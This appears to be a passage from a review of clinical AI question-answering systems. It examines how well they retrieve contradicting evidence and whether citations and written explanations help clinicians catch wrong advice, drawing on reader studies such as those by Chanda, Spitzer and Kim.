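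In July 2026 OpenEvidence added a feature that addresses certainty directly. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as an automated version of GRADE that scores the cited literature while the clinician waits. The feature also covers questions that no expert panel has assessed, which are the majority in everyday practice. This could be very useful, but the description comes from the company.

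Assigning a GRADE rating is hard for a program because the rating covers a whole body of evidence, so its search has to find the studies on both sides. If it retrieves four trials that favour a treatment but misses two that don't, it may wrongly report high certainty. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the program's ratings with those that panels have already given for the same questions. She would first remove the panels' reports from the library so that the program couldn't copy their ratings.

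### Searching for papers that disagree

The main public test of whether systems can find contrary evidence is BioGen, a track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, describe it as participants from GE HealthCare. In 2024, systems had to answer biomedical questions and attribute each statement to supporting documents. The 2025 track has two tasks:

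- **Grounding.** The system receives a question, one sentence of an existing answer and its old citations. It must return up to three new PubMed articles that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it. If it finds both kinds, the contradictions take priority.
- **Attribution.** The system writes an answer of under 250 words, with up to three citations for each sentence.

Contradictions are hard to find partly because a statement and its negation can have similar embeddings. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, two for the topics "melatonin" and "delirium" and one for whether the treatment worked. "Melatonin reduces delirium" might be (3, 3, 0.5) and "melatonin does not reduce delirium" (3, 3, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is 17.75/18.25, or 0.97. A paper on melatonin for jet lag, at (3, 0, 0.5), has a similarity of only 0.71 to the first sentence. Real embeddings have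 hundreds of numbers, but the difficulty is similar because two opposing sentences about the same drug and outcome share almost everything except the "not".

A similarity search will therefore often find papers that contradict a claim, but it can't distinguish them from papers that agree. If 20 papers agree with the claim, two contradict it, and the system keeps five of the 22 more or less at random, it will miss both contradicting papers 59% of the time.

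Sahoo and colleagues compared five search methods on 188 claims from SciFact, 124 with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank. A claim scores 1 if the first correct paper is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, and the method's score is the average across claims.

| Search method | Supporting papers | Contradicting papers |
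|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated versions of each query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords, with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The method in the last row looks for contradictions by retrieving 1,000 abstracts and keeping only the sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". A model trained on clinical text then predicts which of these sentences contradict the claim, and the system returns the first three.

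The filter seems to matter far more than the type of search, although Sahoo and colleagues present the results as a case for keyword search. The last two rows are nearly equal on contradictions, and keywords without the filter did badly. The very low score in the third row is also hard to attribute to embeddings alone, because that method used a complicated scoring formula that the researchers think was badly calibrated. They had another good reason to choose keywords, since an embedding index of PubMed's 30 million documents would need much more memory and computing power.

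The filter would discard statements that contradict the claim without using a negation, such as "Delirium was more common with melatonin." Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that sorting papers into supporting and contradicting ones also misses partial support and effects limited to one group of patients.

Scores were far lower in the competition itself, where systems had to search all of PubMed. With a language model as judge, the best of 23 runs had an F1 of 15.7 out of 100 for contradictions, and the GE HealthCare system came fifth with 8.6. Of the eight runs that human assessors examined, the best had a precision of 8.3% and a recall of 10% on contradictions, and three found none that the assessors accepted. The same eight runs did better on supporting papers, with precision between 30% and 68% under the more lenient of two scoring rules. Some of the sentences may have had few published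 contradictions to find, which would lower every run's score. Even so, if an answer cites no contrary papers, a clinician shouldn't conclude that none exist.

In the attribution task, a system can have good citation scores despite this problem. The GE HealthCare system cited a source for 98.8% of its sentences, compared with an average of 80.2% over 50 runs. Its citations supported their sentences 95.4% of the time and never contradicted them. But the team ran out of time to include its contradiction search, so the model received only documents chosen for support. The score counts a contradiction only when a paper disagrees with the sentence that cites it, so a system can avoid any contradictions on this measure without looking for evidence that disagrees with its answer.

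Human assessors found only 24 of the 30 answers from Sahoo and colleagues' system acceptable, the fewest of the 17 runs they rated and below the organisers' baseline of 26. Nearly all of the system's sentences had citations, largely because of the prompt. In development, about half of GPT-4o's sentences had citations until the researchers added a worked example and told the model to cite every sentence. A model given that instruction has to cite something even when it writes from memory, and Sahoo and colleagues list this post-rationalisation as a significant concern about their system.

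### Whether the evidence fits the patient

An answer can correctly report a strong source that doesn't apply to the patient. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed earlier research on OpenEvidence and asked it specific drug-therapy questions. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool made mistakes in dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and the school warns of a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that didn't apply.

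WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin, says that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources. The miscarriage case also shows that checking each sentence against its source isn't enough, because an accurate summary of an irrelevant study passes that check.

The researchers showed that such errors happen, but we can't estimate how often from a handful of chosen questions.

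To estimate how often answers contain a dangerous dose, pharmacists or physicians would have to mark the answers to a random sample of clinicians' real questions. The sample would have to be large, because if reviewers found no dangerous dose in 300 answers, the true rate could still be about 1%. Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* points out that 33.1% of physicians' questions in the JAMA study concerned treatment, while most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions. The systems' reliability on treatments and doses is therefore still largely unknown.

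Fit is also a matter of degree. In the invented melatonin trial, delirium occurred in 12% of patients on melatonin and 22% on placebo, so treating 100 patients prevented ten cases. Suppose a surgeon asks about a healthy 55-year-old whose risk without treatment is only 4%. If melatonin reduces her risk by the same proportion, it falls to about 2.2%, and treating 100 patients like her prevents about two cases. The trial may well have included people her age. An answer that quotes "12% versus 22%" is accurate, but it makes the benefit look about five times larger than it would be for her.

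Whether the evidence fits the patient also depends on the country. *OpenEvidence*, a 2026 review for Canadian readers, found that the platform's default answers are often written as if the user practises in the United States, and that users elsewhere have to say where they work. The reviewers also asked the same question about cervical screening twice, a month apart, and the second response had ten new references. A clinician who checks that one answer fits can't assume that a colleague asking the same question will see the same evidence.

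In a JAMA editorial of October 2026, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn that a reference does not guarantee that the source was interpreted correctly or is relevant to the patient. According to Jeannot, they also ask whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that develops clinical reasoning. They conclude that the aim should be to improve the ability to understand, evaluate and apply evidence, rather than to make evidence easier to access.

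Clinicians find it hardest to judge whether a study fits their patient when the study is outside their own field. A system could help by showing the patient's age, kidney function and pregnancy status beside the study's entry criteria. A cardiologist reading a dermatology trial could then notice a mismatch without already knowing which criteria to check.

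## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation helps only if the clinician then makes a better decision, whether the explanation is a quoted passage, a citation, a page of reasoning or a patient's kidney function shown beside a trial's entry criteria. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians questions with known answers and recording what they do with a system's advice. Radiologists call such experiments reader studies, and several from 2025 and 2026 tested language models' explanations on physicians.

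### How to run a reader study

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. They choose questions with firm reference answers and collect the system's answer to each one. Some of these answers must be wrong, and the participants must not know which.
2. They randomly assign clinicians to see the advice alone or the advice with an explanation. A third group may get no advice.
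3. Each clinician answers a question unaided, and the software records her answer.
4. She sees the advice, then keeps or changes her answer.
5. The researchers count the changes separately for right and wrong advice.

Without a doctor's unaided answer, researchers can't tell whether the system helped the doctor reach a correct one. They also need the group that sees advice without an explanation, since clinicians often defer to advice whether or not it is explained. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. If every participant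 in a study sees an explanation, researchers can't separate this deference from the effect of the explanation.

In an early study that made this comparison, published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to use an image-reading model to help diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Half of the 457 participants saw the model's decision with an explanation, and the other half saw only the decision (OR Manager, *Study*, 2023). The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop (Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023).

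The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions highlights showing that a model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer could have used those highlights to find the bias, but they did not correct the clinicians' diagnoses. The study covered image models that make one kind of prediction, so it does not show how clinicians respond to explanations in words.

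### Why ratings of trust are no substitute

Asking clinicians whether an explanation increased their trust would cost much less than testing whether it improved their decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviews 10 studies that measured the effect of explanations on trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All 10 studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

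None of these studies assessed how much trust the system deserved, so they can't show whether the increases in trust were justified. Measuring trust can also miss a real benefit. In one of the studies, by Gaube and colleagues, marks on X-rays helped internal medicine and emergency physicians diagnose more accurately but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in the diagnosis.

Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 medical practitioners using a tool for chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones. Earlier interviews by the same team suggest why. Some clinicians skipped explanations because they were long or seemed redundant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

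### Citations and the answers of 46 physicians

Many clinicians ask for links to the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with it. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. The 46 participants came from 21 countries. Of those who had finished training, about three-quarters had at least four years' experience since. Each participant answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

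For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, she kept or changed her own answer. CORA gave only an answer and its sources on these questions, so written reasoning could not have influenced the result.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

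These totals don't show how well the physicians distinguished good advice from bad. For that, the researchers used two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance measures how often people adopt correct advice, and relative self-reliance how often they resist wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = decisions changed to the correct advice / decisions where the physician was wrong at first and the advice was right

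relative self-reliance = decisions where the physician kept her right answer / decisions where she was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both rates exclude decisions in which following the advice could not make a difference. A physician with ideal judgement would score 100% on both, while one who always followed the system would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
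|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to adopt correct advice from CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer. They were also far more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, which happened in 15 of 23 cases with apparent support and 2 of 25 without it. The bottom row looks reasonably balanced and does not show this difference.

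Wrong advice therefore led the physicians to replace 17 right answers. They replaced 23 right answers in all. In the other six cases, CORA seems to have agreed with the physician's right answer, and the physician changed it anyway. A few of the errors in any study of this kind are probably slips or second thoughts.

### How much perceived support reveals

Chanda and colleagues' data also make it possible to calculate how much more likely an answer is to be right when its citations seem to support it. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the researchers took the majority view on whether any citation supported CORA's answer. The reported percentages work out as follows:

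| Majority view | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 143 | 11 |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 |

CORA gave 168 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1 before anyone looked at the citations. The odds rose to 13 to 1 when the citations appeared to support the answer and fell to about 2 to 1 when they did not. Apparent support was therefore useful evidence that an answer was right, but 11 of the 24 wrong answers still looked supported to most of the physicians who checked them.

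Chanda and colleagues write that a supporting source could not have existed for a wrong answer. That is a little too strong, since a textbook can disagree with an examination's answer key. But their main explanation is convincing. A passage about the right disease or drug may lack the fact that decides the question, and physicians didn't reliably notice that it was missing.

They also conclude that when the physicians found the evidence unsupportive, their judgement served them well, but the physicians would have done better in those cases by accepting CORA's answers. CORA alone was right in 50 of them, and the physician's initial answer alone was right in 25. The physicians' final answers were right in 40 of these 75 cases. They resisted nearly all the wrong advice but also rejected 33 of CORA's 50 correct answers.

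Across the whole study, physicians would also have done better by simply copying CORA's answer, which was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, while the physicians were right in 82.6%. Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

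How much a clinician gains by deferring to the system depends on which of them is usually right when they disagree, so it would be rash to conclude that doctors should copy its answer. Suppose a consultant is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with a system in her own field, and the system is right in the other 30. If she behaved like these physicians when they saw supportive citations, she would adopt about 23 of the system's 30 correct answers and keep about 24 of her own 70 correct answers. She would be right 47 times, compared with 70 if she had always kept her own answer.

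### Whether the citations caused the change

The physicians judged the support themselves, and the researchers didn't assign it at random. Since the physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer, their ratings may partly reflect their decisions to change their own answers. A doctor who realises she was probably wrong may rate the passage's support more generously, even if she would have changed her answer without it. Some questions may also have had a tempting wrong option that would mislead a physician with or without a source.

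The groups that received wrong advice were small, with 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance run from 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 percentage points.

Everyone in the study who saw CORA's answer also saw its citations. Some of the 11.8-point gain may therefore have come from the answer alone, and some from a second look at the question, so the study can't show that citations improved decisions. It also found that physicians can check the sources and still accept a wrong answer.

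The procedure also differed from ordinary use in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Everyone had to judge every citation, which busy clinicians won't do. But the researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a familiar name might have made a wrong answer more persuasive. They used only questions for which the search rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

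Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these effects. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, and would show some answers without sources. The study would need many participants or many planted errors, because a good system makes few mistakes that can be used to test whether physicians resist wrong advice. Only 48 of the 736 decisions (6.5%) could be used for this.

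If researchers expect physicians to resist 65% of wrong advice without citations and 45% with them, they would need about 96 such decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate in this study, that means about 92 physicians per group answering 16 questions each. If half of the advice were wrong, roughly 20 per group might be enough, but physicians who met that many errors could become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. Both group sizes are somewhat low because answers from the same physician tend to be similar.

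### Written reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, included a group with little or no explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group had no support, and the other three saw output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, each in a different format. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, which gave 2,020 assessments.

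| Format | Radiologists | Model's diagnosis correct | Gain over no support, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 30 | 65% (first), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The radiologists who saw written reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning let the radiologists assess the advice, so they followed it when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. This is possible in principle even if the reasoning isn't faithful.

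The data give this account little support. The model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, and 15 when it gave little or no explanation. Each case is worth 5 points, so one extra correct diagnosis could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

The researchers checked for this by restricting the comparison to cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The advantage disappeared:

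| Format | Correct diagnoses on matched cases |
|---|---|
| No support | 77.6% |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 89.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

The list of diagnoses, which had helped least overall, now had the highest score. But this check is also weak. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the scores with support are so high that the model was probably right on every case. If so, the radiologists had no model errors to catch, and the check couldn't have measured whether a format helps them do that.

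The cases where the model was wrong are therefore the most informative. Radiologists who saw written reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so 30.6% of the time when any explanation given contained errors, and 25.0% when it was correct. Based on the number of cases and radiologists, the combined rate for these two conditions is about 34 of 120 decisions, or 28%. Written reasoning evidently didn't help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses.

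The radiologists' responses to correct diagnoses suggest that the full reasoning persuaded them. When a correct diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, they accepted it 94.0% of the time with the full reasoning and 81.2% of the time with the brief output. If they had been evaluating the argument, the faulty reasoning should have made them more hesitant.

One result does support Spitzer and colleagues' account. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, written reasoning still did better than the brief output (odds ratio about 1.7). But the model may have been right on different cases in different formats, and some cases are much easier to recognise once a radiologist has the right suggestion. The radiologists also didn't record an unaided answer first, so one who reached the model's diagnosis on her own counts as having followed it.

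Radiologists did worst on wrong advice when they saw the list of five diagnoses, choosing the model's incorrect first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors often use such lists to avoid settling too early on one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can make people less likely to think of other options, though the list in this study included four alternatives to the first suggestion.

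GPT-4's diagnoses were slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning, so a developer could reasonably have it do so. But showing that reasoning to users may not protect them from the model's errors. Asking users wouldn't have revealed any of this, because the groups found the different formats about equally helpful.

### When a better argument is for the wrong diagnosis

In a study of the quality of the written reasoning, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, researchers at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases (AuntMinnie, *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). The readers first worked unaided and later had help from one of two models assigned at random, according to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a commentary by the vendor RT Medical. GPT-5, given radiologists' descriptions of the images, was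 right on 76% of cases, and GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right on 27%.

Higher-quality reasoning made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of incorrect ones, these odds ratios would change those rates to about 16% and 53%, respectively.

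In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. The model's reasoning had scored 4 out of 5 for quality. In another case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of five readers misdiagnosed it at first, but all five diagnosed it correctly after reading the model's reasoning, which scored 5 out of 5.

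These cases also suggest another explanation for the result. Synovial sarcoma is quite close to the correct diagnosis and fits much of what the scan shows, so a model can argue for it well, but readers might have found it tempting even without the argument. The researchers measured the quality of the reasoning but did not vary it while keeping the diagnosis the same, so the odds ratios can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of a plausible diagnosis. They still don't support a developer's hope that clearer reasoning will expose the model's mistakes.

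Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reasoning by showing it separately from the suggested diagnoses. They gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five real admission records each from patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians diagnosed each case first on their own, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's 10 most likely diagnoses, and again after reading its reasoning and analysis.

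The list significantly improved the physicians' scores, mainly among those who weren't blood specialists. Average scores rose slightly further with the reasoning, but not significantly. With so few physicians, a small benefit is still possible. The reasoning was also at a disadvantage because physicians always saw it after the list, which had given them the most useful information, and they may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

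Yu and colleagues also report that reading the reasoning did not undo the effect of a list that lacked the correct diagnosis. Compared with a list that included it, such a list raised the odds that a physician's answer failed to improve by a factor of about 46 before the physician read the reasoning and 54 afterward. The intervals for these ratios run from about 6 to more than 5,000. Much of this effect is unsurprising, since a list that omits the correct diagnosis is unlikely to lead a physician to it. The odds also combine unchanged answers with worse ones, so they don't show how many physicians the list misled.

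The physicians rated the model's information poorly when it was wrong, but they gave those ratings after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore do not show whether the physicians had recognised the bad advice on their own.

### Sources and explanations for lay users

The cleanest comparison of sources with written explanations used members of the public. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help. Each participant saw answers from a supposed AI system called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. An answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

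The first two columns of figures below show how often participants were right. The last two, calculated from the first two, show what overall accuracy would be if half of the system's answers were wrong, as in the experiment, and if only 5% were.

| Participants saw | System right | System wrong | Overall, half wrong | Overall, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
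| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction, perhaps because a fluent paragraph gave people less reason to look further.

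The last column shows how a developer could miss this. If her system is right 95% of the time and she tests only overall accuracy, she will choose to show both. Her users would then be right on 23.1% of the questions that the system gets wrong, when sources alone would have left them right on 31.8%. (People might of course treat a system that is nearly always right differently from Theta.)

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. This difference may arise because more careful people click more. Most of those who clicked still got the answer wrong, although the researchers had found the sources real, relevant and mostly accurate.

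Participants noticed some contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions.

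The percentages don't carry over to a clinic, because physicians know far more about medicine than these participants knew about South America, and a wrong prescription has more serious consequences than a wrong quiz answer. The comparison with Chanda and colleagues is still useful, because the citations the physicians saw sometimes only appeared to support the answer, while Kim and colleagues' links usually led to accurate information. Sources may reduce over-reliance when they contradict a wrong answer and increase it when they only share its topic.

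### Designs that might reduce over-reliance

Researchers have suggested many ways to make clinicians more careful with wrong advice, but have tested few of them well enough to show whether they work.

| Design | Evidence from clinicians |
|---|---|
| The clinician answers before she sees the advice | Chanda, Yu and their colleagues did this with every participant, so they had no comparison group |
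| She judges each source before she can change her answer | Chanda and colleagues did this with every participant, again without a comparison group |
| The system warns her when its search found little, or when a source only matches the topic | Chanda and colleagues propose it for testing |
| The system asks her to confirm her decision, or shows her an alternative view | Naiseh and colleagues proposed it after design sessions with eight participants |
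| The system withholds or labels answers in which it has little confidence | Yu and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |
| The system points out contradictions in its explanation | None here; Kim and colleagues' participants were lay users |
| The clinician takes a course on AI | Trained physicians still reasoned less accurately after wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group |

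In a trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course may have reduced the harm, but it didn't prevent it. Reminding physicians that advice comes from a machine also seems unlikely to help much. In another experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

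Chanda and colleagues suggest requiring clinicians to check the sources explicitly before revising an answer. The physicians in their study already had to judge every passage before they could change anything, yet they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where wrong advice seemed supported. Without a group that skipped this step, we can't tell whether it prevented even more errors. The result does suggest that it is too easy to say yes when asked whether a passage supports an answer.

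A more specific question might work better. In the warfarin example, the system could ask the physician to select the words in source 6 that recommend halving the dose. She would find none and couldn't complete the step. Asking this for every sentence would be far too slow, but an operator could reserve it for doses and for advice that contradicts what the clinician has just entered. A trial would need to compare the system with and without the step, and include enough wrong advice to measure the difference.

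Asking clinicians for their own answer first may make the system's advice less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support for general practitioners in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis and had little effect afterwards. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did benefit from late advice, so the drawback may be smaller when the system's answer includes citations. A randomised comparison of the two orders could settle this, as long as the researchers report results for right and wrong advice separately, since early advice is likely to increase acceptance of both.

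The evidence that expertise protects clinicians is stronger than the evidence for any of these designs. AuntMinnie reports that in the *Radiology* study, greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). The very experienced mammogram readers also did better than the others, though they still made many errors. But clinicians often ask question-answering systems about fields other than their own, whereas Chanda and colleagues tested physicians who work in dermatology on dermatology questions, and Spitzer and colleagues tested radiologists on scans. Reader studies should include physicians answering questions outside their specialty.
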